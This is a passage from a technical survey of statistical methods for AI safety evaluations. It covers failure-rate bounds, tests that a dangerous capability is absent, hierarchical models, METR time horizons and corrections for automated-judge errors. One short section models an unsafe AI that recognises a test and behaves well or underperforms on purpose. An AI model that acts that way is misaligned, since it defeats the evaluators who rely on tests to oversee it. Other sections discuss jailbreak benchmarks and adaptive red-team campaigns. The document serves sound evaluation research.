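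For predictions, the whole posterior distribution is more useful than its upper bound. Under the uniform prior, the mean failure rate after 1,000 clean trials is 1 in 1,002, which implies about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The chance that the next 1,000 uses are also clean is about 50%.

Using an upper bound can make a calculation less cautious. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule-of-three upper bound on the test's false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that the child has the disorder, while the mean of a posterior that includes expert knowledge gives 5.3%. An AI developer would make the same mistake by using an upper bound on a monitor's false-alarm rate to judge whether an alert is real.

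Few developers could defend every detail of a prior, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that these details can lead to dangerously unsound conclusions when there are no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by asking for only part of a prior and assuming the least favourable version of the rest. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the basic method. Suppose an assessor has a prior confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε and wants to show that it is at most b, a less demanding level. The worst case puts the favourable belief exactly at ε and the rest just above b, so after n clean trials

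confidence ≥ θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

If an assessor is initially 50% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, then after 1,000 trials without a failure they can be at least 71% sure that it is at most 1 in 1,000. Reaching 95% would take about 3,270 trials without a failure.

### Testing a claim that a capability is absent

Developers also want to claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, such as giving useful help with building a weapon. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that tests establish only a lower limit on what a model can do. A statistical claim of absence therefore has to specify a rate, such as "the model succeeds in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts".

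Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat this claim as a one-sided test. The test assumes that the model is dangerous, with a rate of at least p_u, until the data make that assumption implausible. If the model never succeeds in n attempts, the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this favourable at the threshold rate, is

(1 − p_u)^n

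After 1,000 trials with no failures, we can reject a failure rate of 1% (p = 0.00004) but not one of 0.1% (p = 0.37). *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) explains that this test is the same calculation as the exact upper bound.

Small samples rarely provide enough evidence to reject a test's starting assumption, so a small test that assumes the model is harmless will usually seem to support that assumption. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which covers experiments on how much AI helps people cause harm, therefore advises against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. It recommends showing that the effect lies within limits set beforehand, and using enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited findings that models lacked a capability came from tests too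 small to support the policy claims attached to them.

To choose n beforehand, the developer needs a threshold failure rate, an acceptable risk of clearing a dangerous model and an acceptable risk of failing a safe one. Suppose the threshold is 0.1% and the acceptable risk of clearing a dangerous model is 5%. The last column below gives the chance that a model passes if its true failure rate is 0.01%, a tenth of the threshold.

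| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the safer model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | About 6,290 | 97% |

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest trials, but this safer model would fail it about a quarter of the time. The developer must set the number of allowed failures before seeing the results, because raising it after a failure would increase the risk of clearing a dangerous model.

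Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts for each model. If a model is tested on 299 prompts and never fails, that is enough to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%.

Testing for several capabilities requires a further adjustment. If a model has ten dangerous capabilities and each independent test has a 5% chance of missing one, the chance of missing at least one is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by ten, which raises the number of clean trials needed at the 0.1% threshold from 2,995 to 5,296 per capability. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends lenient corrections because strict ones can hide real risks. That advice suits tests that assume a model is harmless, but in tests that assume it is dangerous,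 a stricter correction makes the model harder to clear.

A sequential test can save trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The sequential probability ratio test compares p_u with a safe rate p_s and keeps a running total. Each failure adds ln(p_u / p_s), and each clean trial adds ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)], which is negative. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) gives the standard stopping points:

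- Clear the model when the total falls to ln[β / (1 − α)].
- Judge it dangerous when the total rises to ln[(1 − β) / α].

Here β is the risk of clearing a dangerous model and α the risk of rejecting a safe one. With both at 5%, p_u at 1% and p_s at 0.1%, the test clears the model after 326 clean trials. An early failure adds about 254 clean trials to the requirement. A fixed-size test with the same error limits needs about 630 trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent. These error rates hold only if the tester follows the stopping rule rather than stopping whenever the results look good.

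### How far a clean result can shift belief

Kaur asks how much a clean result should change someone's belief that a model has an unacceptable failure rate p_u instead of a safe rate p_s. The likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

and multiplying the prior odds of the unacceptable rate by Λ gives the new odds. Kaur usually sets p_s at half of p_u, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. To separate 1% from 0.5%, a clean run needs 138 prompts to halve the odds and 458 to divide them by ten.

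Rarer failures are much harder to rule out. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A run with no failures on all 520 is 0.77 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%, so someone who began with even odds on the two rates should still give the higher one about a 43% chance. The test of 1,000 prompts reduces that chance only to 38%.

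For rare failures, the number of clean prompts needed to reach a target ratio τ is approximately

n ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s)

Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the largest shift in belief that one result can produce within a given testing budget. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if p_u is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 72,000. This limit depends partly on the choice of p_s. If p_s were a hundredth of p_u instead of half, the test would need about half as many prompts, but very rare failures would still be hard to rule out.

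The target can come from the costs of the decision. If releasing an unsafe model would be L times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds that the model is unsafe are O, the developer should release it only if

Λ ≤ 1 / (L × O)

With even odds and L = 100, a test with no failures needs 915 prompts when p_u is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

The same comparison applies to a single failure. In a test of 520 prompts, exactly one failure is 1.54 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%. But it is nearly 7 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average. One failure can therefore be evidence that failures are less common than the tester feared.

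### Why separating safe from unsafe models matters more than success

The limit on 100,000 prompts applies to a fixed set of prompts with a fixed judge. Skilled testers who adapt their attacks can get much more evidence from a single attempt. Let q_u be the probability that a testing procedure produces a failure in an unsafe model, and q_s the probability that it does so in an acceptably safe one. When the procedure produces no failure, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of

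(1 − q_s) / (1 − q_u)

| Procedure finds a failure in an unsafe model | In a safe model | Odds fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 0% | 2 |

These rates are illustrative. An attack success rate alone doesn't show how much evidence a clean result provides. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against every model, its failure provides no evidence. If it succeeds half the time against unsafe models and never against safe ones, its failure halves the odds that the model is unsafe. By Kaur's calculation, one clean campaign of the kind in the first row provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at rates of 0.1% and 0.05%.

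To measure q_u, testers can run the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. That measurement is also uncertain. If a procedure catches the control model in all 20 runs, the exact upper bound on its miss rate is still 13.9%. The rate for safe models is harder to measure, because testers need models they already know are acceptable.

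### When the trials are not independent

Near-duplicate prompts can make a test seem much larger than it is. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared ways of choosing 100 school mathematics problems. When each problem came from a different template, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time. With ten variants of each of ten templates, coverage fell to 51%, although the intervals were about as wide.

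A common correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 526 independent ones, and the upper bound after a run with no failures rises from 0.30% to about 0.57%. With a correlation of 0.74, which Qiu estimated for the mathematics templates, the same 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 131, and the bound is 2.3%. Kaur cautions that this correction is only a rough guide, and statistical models of the clusters work better.

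A run with no failures gives no information about ρ, since all its results are the same. A developer can instead estimate ρ from earlier models' results. In a study of coding tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu used results from ten earlier systems to predict how much the spread of a typical new system's scores would widen if the test were concentrated on fewer projects. The median prediction was within 3% for tests that covered at least two projects.

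Adaptive testing breaks independence in another way. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each in response to the last answer, has run one campaign, which is a single trial. Counting it as 100 trials exaggerates the evidence. If ten experts each run one such campaign independently and find no failures, the upper bound on the chance that a campaign finds a failure is 26%. To add an independent trial, the developer has to start a new campaign with a different tester or random seed and no shared information.

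Salako and Zhao studied similar problems in conventional software, where failures can cluster because one error corrupts the program's internal state or because difficult conditions persist. They found that assuming that outcomes are independent can make reliability claims too optimistic. In some of their scenarios, a run without failures justified less confidence than a run with a few. This may be because a system whose successes come in long streaks can produce a run without failures despite a high overall failure rate, while isolated failures followed by successes are evidence against such streaks.

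A model that behaves strategically could make all 1,000 results depend on a single decision. If it recognises the test and decides to behave well, every answer will be clean however it would behave with real users. Suppose there is a probability s that an unsafe model would do this, and that it otherwise fails independently with probability p_u. Then

P(clean run | unsafe model) = s + (1 − s)(1 − p_u)^n

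This probability never falls below s, however large n is. If s is 10%, no number of clean answers can reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by more than a factor of ten. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore expects anyone who claims that a model lacks a capability to provide evidence that the model did not deliberately underperform and that the testers tried hard enough to bring the capability out. It also says that confidence in such a claim should fall as the model's results approach the danger threshold.

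## Statistical models that separate sources of variation

A developer who wants more evidence can write new prompts or sample the old ones again. Answers to the same prompt tend to agree, so ten answers to each of 100 prompts carry less information than one answer to each of 1,000 prompts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found strong agreement between repeated attempts at the same software task by 26 AI systems. In 83% of the sets of attempts, all the attempts succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent after accounting for task length.

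### The variance of a failure rate

Answers differ because each run draws tokens at random, some prompts cause failures more often than others, and topics and test set-ups vary. A set-up includes the temperature, the standing instructions and any tools the model can use.

For runs and prompts alone, let σ_P² be the variance of the per-prompt failure probability p_i across prompts, and let σ_R² be the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which is the variance of a single answer to a given prompt. Averaging r answers to one prompt divides the second variance by r but leaves the first unchanged. Averaging over m randomly chosen prompts then divides both by m:

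Var(p̂) = σ_P² / m + σ_R² / (m r)

Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on average, so the two variances add up to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and suppose they are equal. The table gives the standard error (the square root of the variance) for a test of 100 prompts.

| Answers per prompt | Total answers | Standard error for the wider population of prompts | Standard error for these 100 prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
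| 1 | 100 | 3.0 points | 2.1 points |
| 2 | 200 | 2.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 500 | 2.3 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.1 points | 0.2 points |

When estimating the failure rate across the wider population of prompts, collecting more than about five answers per prompt hardly reduces the standard error, because the first term of the formula stays at 0.045/100. One answer to each of 1,000 different prompts would give a standard error of 0.9 points, compared with 2.2 points for ten answers to each of 100 prompts. In the design effect, ρ is σ_P² / (σ_P² + σ_R²), which is 0.5 here, so the 1,000 answers to 100 prompts are equivalent to about 182 independent ones. If the developer only wants the failure rate on those 100 prompts, the first term disappears and more answers per prompt keep reducing the standard error.

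The best number of repeats also depends on cost. For a fixed budget, the standard error for the wider population is smallest when

r = √[(σ_R² / σ_P²) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of an answer)]

With equal variances and a new prompt that costs 25 times as much as an answer, the developer should sample five answers per prompt.

Topics add a third term, σ_T² / t, where t is the number of topics. In the example, suppose 0.010 of the total variance lies between topics, 0.035 between prompts on the same topic and 0.045 between runs. With ten answers to each of 100 prompts, the standard error is 4.9 points if the prompts cover five topics and 3.0 points if they cover 20. Set-ups add a similar term, which a test with a single set-up can neither reduce nor estimate. This term matters if the developer wants the result to apply to other set-ups.

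Let f_i be the share of the r answers to prompt i that fail. The average of f_i(1 − f_i) × r / (r − 1) across prompts estimates the variance between runs, σ_R². Subtracting σ_R² / r from the variance of the f_i estimates the variance between prompts, σ_P². Separating the two requires at least two answers per prompt. If no answers fail, both estimates are zero, so the developer has to use values from earlier models or harder tests.

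### Refusals that change from run to run

*The Instability of Safety* (December 2025, revised October 2026) tested four open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on 876 harmful prompts from two public sets. It sampled each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The share of prompts that received more than one label ranged from 18% for Gemma to 28% for Qwen 3. Some of this variation was between refusal and partial compliance, and counting the two as one label lowers the average share from 25% to 11%.

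Flip rates are hard to compare between studies because they depend on how many answers the tester samples. A prompt with a 5% failure probability has a 23% chance of producing at least one failure in five answers and a 64% chance in 20.

The study also measured how often a single run gives a misleading result. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer disagreed with the majority label of all 20 answers on 7.5% of prompts, and the majority of three answers disagreed with it on 4.9%. When the temperature was fixed and answers were compared with the majority of five, a single answer disagreed on 1.3% of prompts at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.

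The majority label is a lenient safety standard because a model that complies in 9 of 20 attempts can still be labelled "refusal". A per-prompt failure probability of 45% would be more useful to a developer. At least one full compliance occurred in 454 of the 3,504 model-prompt combinations, and for these the median expected number of attempts an attacker would need was two. This median excludes prompts on which compliance was too rare to appear in 20 answers.

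The consistency of answers varied much more with the prompt's topic than with the temperature. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the average share of answers that matched the majority from 97.7% to 94.2%. The share was 57% for prompts about copyrighted material and 99% for prompts about self-harm. This gap is large, although the study sorted prompts into topics afterwards by keyword and only 15 concerned self-harm. All four models are small, so the flip rates may not apply to the leading models.

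### From a benchmark to the questions it stands for

The NIST report AI 800-3, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the tested questions, from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar questions. It compares ways of estimating both, using 22 leading models and three public benchmarks.

The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy affects which conclusions are justified. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In those cases, one model did better on the benchmark's questions, but the test doesn't show that it is better at questions of that kind in general. The usual standard error, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalised accuracy but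 too large for benchmark accuracy.

NIST recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a type of statistical model common in other fields. A basic version for failures is

ln[p_ij / (1 − p_ij)] = μ + a_j + b_i, with b_i ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here p_ij is the probability that AI model j fails on prompt i. The left side is the log-odds of failure, a scale on which the effects of model and prompt can be added without pushing the probability below 0 or above 1. The term a_j is the effect of model j, and b_i is the difficulty of prompt i, treated as a random draw from a bell curve whose width σ is estimated from the data. The method is called "mixed" because it combines fixed terms such as a_j with random ones such as b_i.

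To get the generalised failure rate, the evaluator averages the failure probability over the whole bell curve of prompt difficulties, including those of untested prompts. Suppose μ + a_j is −4 and σ is 2. A prompt of average difficulty then has a failure probability of 1.8%, but the average over all prompts is 6.8%, because the most difficult 2% of prompts cause failures more than half the time. Reporting the figure for an average prompt would understate the failure rate by a factor of nearly four.

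In NIST's comparisons, the GLMM gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to simple averaging, but with narrower intervals because it makes more assumptions. For example, it assumes that prompt difficulties follow a single bell curve. This describes them badly if the AI model refuses nearly everything but fails on one rare kind of prompt, and the narrow interval may then be wrong. NIST notes that a GLMM gives evaluators some ways to check its assumptions. The method also can't correct for a benchmark that isn't a fair sample of the wider population.

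### Partial pooling and small samples

Topics within a safety test often have few prompts each. An evaluator could analyse each topic separately, which gives very uncertain estimates, or combine them all, which hides real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each topic's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the topic has less data. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, in *HiBayES*, provide a framework and software for this from UK AISI. The framework builds on hierarchical Bayesian models, and a simple one for failures has this form:

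y_d ~ Binomial(n_d, p_d)

ln[p_d / (1 − p_d)] = μ + u_d

u_d ~ Normal(0, τ²)

In topic d, y_d of the n_d answers are failures and p_d is the true failure rate. The overall level is μ, u_d is the topic's difference from that level, and τ measures how much topics vary. The evaluator sets prior distributions for μ and τ, then calculates credible intervals for all the unknown quantities together. The evaluator can also add terms for subtopics, individual prompts or different AI models.

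The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a Beta distribution in place of the bell curve. Suppose all the data together suggest that failure rates average 5% and vary between topics following a Beta(2, 38) distribution. In estimating any one topic's rate, this distribution counts as much as 40 earlier answers.

| Failures in the topic | Rate from this topic alone | Rate after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
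| 0 in 10 | 0% | 4% |
| 2 in 10 | 20% | 8% |
| 40 in 200 | 20% | 17.5% |

The two topics with a raw rate of 20% end up with very different estimates, because two failures in ten answers could easily be due to chance. Pooling reduces the average error across topics, but it can hide a problem in a topic with few prompts. If the model truly fails on 20% of prompts about nerve agents and the test includes only ten of them, the pooled estimate is much too low. A developer who has reason to expect a topic to differ from the others should therefore test it with more prompts or give it a separate prior.

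Luettgau and colleagues intend the framework for tests with fewer than 20 data points, which matters when a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. A UK AISI post with the same title, *HiBayES*, describes three tests of the method on public benchmarks. The first used one model and several benchmarks of unequal size. Standard tests of averages often require discarding or padding data in this situation, but the method did not. The second used two models, and the method found differences similar to those found by the standard tests. The third used agent tasks that models tended to solve either always or never. The version of the method that fit best allowed repeated attempts at a task to agree more often than independent attempts would. The true success rates on these benchmarks are unknown, so the tests can't show how often the method's intervals contain them.

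Pooling also affects the bound on the failure rate when a model gives 1,000 answers without a failure. If the answers cover 20 topics with 50 prompts each, the 95% upper bound is 5.8% for each topic analysed alone, but 0.30% if all topics share one rate. A hierarchical analysis gives each topic a bound between these two values, depending on τ, the spread of failure rates across topics. Since data without failures contain almost no information about τ, its prior largely determines the bound.

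### The worst prompt

A developer may care less about the average than about the prompt on which the model fails most. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, an extended version of the workshop paper *Bayesian Evaluation of Blackbox LLM Behavior*, estimate a separate failure probability for each prompt by giving it its own Beta prior and updating that prior with the prompt's results. The evaluator can then draw thousands of random values from the updated distributions to find the probable range of any summary, such as the average failure probability, the number of prompts above a threshold or the highest failure probability.

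In a test on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, refused most prompts more than 95% of the time. But there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one prompt less than 2% of the time, so anyone who found that prompt would get a harmful answer on almost every attempt. In another test, one run of a small GPT-5.4 model suggested that it could answer 17 of 27 web-search questions, but repeated runs showed that its success rate was above 90% on only about six.

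Repeats cost money, so Kher and colleagues choose the next prompt by where another answer should reduce the uncertainty most. This method needed 43% to 44% fewer answers to count the prompts above a given success rate on two agent benchmarks. On JailbreakBench, it saved no answers when the threshold was 95% refusal, because confirming such a high rate took many answers on nearly every prompt. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it needed 54% to 84% fewer answers.

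Giving every prompt a separate prior can distort the estimated average failure rate. With a uniform prior, one clean answer leaves an estimated failure probability of one in three for that prompt. If each of 1,000 prompts has one clean answer, the estimated average failure rate is 33%, with a credible interval of about 32% to 35%, although the model never failed. A uniform prior on a single shared rate does not cause this problem, but a thousand independent uniform priors together imply a strong belief that the average is high. A hierarchical model avoids this by estimating the typical rate from all the prompts together, and Kher and colleagues name it as a future extension.

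### METR's time horizon

The choice of statistical model matters most when there are few data near the value being estimated. This has happened with the time horizon, a measure of AI capability from the research non-profit METR. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that the system has a 50% chance of completing. It reflects the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the system can work on its own. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

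METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results:

p = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^β]

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes. The test has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each system typically attempts each task eight times. Each task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one.

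METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap:

1. Draw task families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data.
2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks in the same way, and within each task draw attempts.
3. Fit the curve to the new data and record the horizon.
4. Repeat many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons.

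Resampling whole families of tasks preserves the tendency of similar tasks to succeed or fail together. This gives a wider interval that reflects the uncertainty better than a bootstrap that resampled only attempts, which would treat about 1,800 results as independent.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is so high because no task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours, so few results show where the system starts to fail. Adding long tasks reduces this uncertainty. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 then fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the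 rest.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had included a regularisation term, a penalty on β², that made every curve slightly too flat. For strong systems, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted logistic curve in the same way, because a steep curve predicts almost certain success on short tasks. When METR's analyst counted every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change improved the model's results. Several other reasonable analyses also gave lower figures.

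| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard logistic fit | 12 h |
| Same slope β for all systems | About 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in human task times | 7 h 38 min |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Unpublished tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

The version with one slope for all systems best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The correction for human times is much less certain. It works by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizon changes and extrapolating back to zero noise. METR's analyst could not rule out any true effect from zero to a 60% reduction. All five figures lie inside the published interval, but a company that required extra safeguards for systems with horizons above eight hours would reach different decisions depending on which row it used.

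ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans leave out people who tried a task and failed. Including those attempts raised the estimated time horizons by 28% to 47%, and allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened their uncertainty intervals by 14%.

Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Their estimates beat the logistic baseline on all 12 of their measures of predictive accuracy, and most of the improvement was for older systems with horizons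 of 2 to 15 minutes.

The trend is more robust than the individual estimates. In ErnestScribbler's analyses, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10%, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth is exponential. An error that multiplies every system's horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

The original tasks can no longer measure the newest systems reliably. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The updated suite has much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's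 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, AI models had to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Such tasks extend the suite's range, but the time humans need may predict their difficulty less well than it does for software tasks.

### What the components diagnose

A success rate of 50% can mean that a system is erratic on every task or that it reliably does half of them. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

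The remedy for a model's failures depends on whether they are spread across many prompts or concentrated on a few. Suppose two models each give ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and each fails in 100 of the 10,000 answers. The first model's failures fall on 96 different prompts, about as many as chance would produce if every prompt had a 1% failure probability, so the estimate of the between-prompt variance σ_P² is close to zero. The second model fails every time on ten prompts and never on the others, so the variance between repeated answers to the same prompt, σ_R², is zero and all the variation lies between prompts.

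The developer of the second model should read the ten prompts and look for a shared feature, such as a language, a disguise or a gap in the safety training. Further training or an input filter can target that feature. The developer should then retest with new prompts of the same kind, because the model may have learned to refuse only the original ten.

No such feature exists for the first model, so useful remedies act on every answer, such as an output filter or broader safety training. Limiting retries also helps, because each retry is another chance of failure. A lower temperature makes the model more consistent, but it can turn a prompt that usually causes a failure into one that always does.

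Variation between topics suggests that the rules or the training are unclear in some areas, as with the copyright prompts. If most of the variation is between set-ups, the developer can restrict the model to the safer ones or test each one separately before release. An average can hide such differences. In NIST's data, models scored about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the table task, but their results varied more from one question to another. Taking the majority of several answers would therefore probably help more on the fallacy task.

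The judge can distort this diagnosis. Mislabelling the same harmless answer every time makes the prompt look like a reliable cause of failure, while erratic labelling makes the model look erratic. In *The Instability of Safety*, the judge gave different labels to 3.6% of pairs of identical answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.4% of those from Llama 3.1. Having the judge label the same stored answers several times reveals erratic labels, but finding consistent mistakes requires a comparison with a more reliable judge.

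## Errors made by automated judges

People can't read every answer in a large test, so evaluators often use another language model as the judge. To measure how often it errs, they have people label a sample of the answers and compare the labels. The overall share of matching labels doesn't show whether the judge misses failures or reports false ones. In *Reading Scene States* (2026), a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 50 answers. All four disagreements were failures that the judge missed, so it reported a failure rate of 72% where the human majority found 80%.

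Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. In this example the judge flagged 36 of 40 failures, a sensitivity of 90%, and passed all ten acceptable answers. Ten answers are too few to estimate specificity precisely, and its exact 95% lower bound is 74%.

### Correcting a failure rate

Let θ be the true failure rate and p the share of answers that the judge flags. Some flags fall on true failures and the rest on acceptable answers:

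p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails if a judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because such a judge flags failures and acceptable answers at the same rate.

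Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In 100,000 answers, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 acceptable answers. It reports a failure rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and 92% of its flags are false. The correction recovers the true rate:

(0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001

Correcting the measured failure rate for the judge's errors works only if the evaluator knows the judge's specificity almost exactly. Entering 98.9% instead of 99% gives an impossible failure rate of −0.01%, and entering 99.1% gives 0.21%, about twice the true rate. Measuring the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 acceptable answers with human labels.

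Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with rare diseases. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that the correction often produces negative estimates and treats the accuracy of the test as known. Some researchers replace negative values with zero, as in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*. In a safety evaluation, readers could mistake such a zero for evidence that the behaviour is absent, so the upper end of the interval matters more than the estimate.

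False flags outnumber correct ones in practice too. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes 1,435 responses to harmless prompts. Human labellers found 45 of them harmful, while the automated judges flagged 352. The judges flagged 23% of the acceptable responses and missed 42% of the harmful ones, which implies that only about 26 of the 352 flags were correct.

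The judge that flagged none of the developer's 1,000 answers rarely raises false alarms on such answers, since a specificity of 99% would have produced about ten. But it may miss failures. The flag rate is at least the failure rate times the sensitivity, so dividing the upper bound on the flag rate by the sensitivity gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The usual bound of 0.30% rises to 0.33% if the sensitivity is 90% and to 0.60% if it is 50%. If the only evidence for the sensitivity is that the judge caught 18 of 20 known failures, allowing for uncertainty in both the flag rate and the sensitivity raises the bound to 0.54%.

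### How uncertain the corrected rate is

A corrected rate is uncertain because both the test set and the human-labelled set are finite. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes both sources. With n answers in the test set, and m₀ acceptable answers and m₁ failures in the labelled set, its 95% margin is approximately

±1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)

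The full version adds a few imaginary right and wrong verdicts to each count, so that a perfect record in a small sample doesn't imply certainty.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 135 of 1,000 answers as failures. The corrected failure rate is 10%. If the judge's error rates were estimated from 200 other answers labelled by people, 20 of them failures, the margin of error is ±4.5 percentage points. Treating those error rates as known would shrink it to ±2.5 points, which is too narrow. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals around the raw judge score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

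When failures are uncommon, most of the human labels should go to acceptable answers, because small errors in the specificity affect the estimated failure rate most. Splitting the 200 labels equally between failures and acceptable answers would widen the margin to ±5.2 points.

Instead of correcting a judge's estimate, people could spend the same effort labelling a random sample and counting the failures themselves. Lee and colleagues calculated when using the judge gives a more precise estimate, assuming that it can label unlimited answers. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the corrected estimate is more precise than the human count only for failure rates between about 6% and 94%. If both are 99%, the range is 1% to 99%. They tested seven judges on comparisons of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, although one judge was accurate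 enough on an easier benchmark.

An automated judge is a poor way to estimate a failure rate of 0.1%. If the judge's specificity is 99%, as measured on 1,000 acceptable answers, the corrected failure rate has a margin of about ±0.7 percentage points, however many answers the judge labels. Labelling 1,000 random answers by hand would give a standard error less than a third as large.
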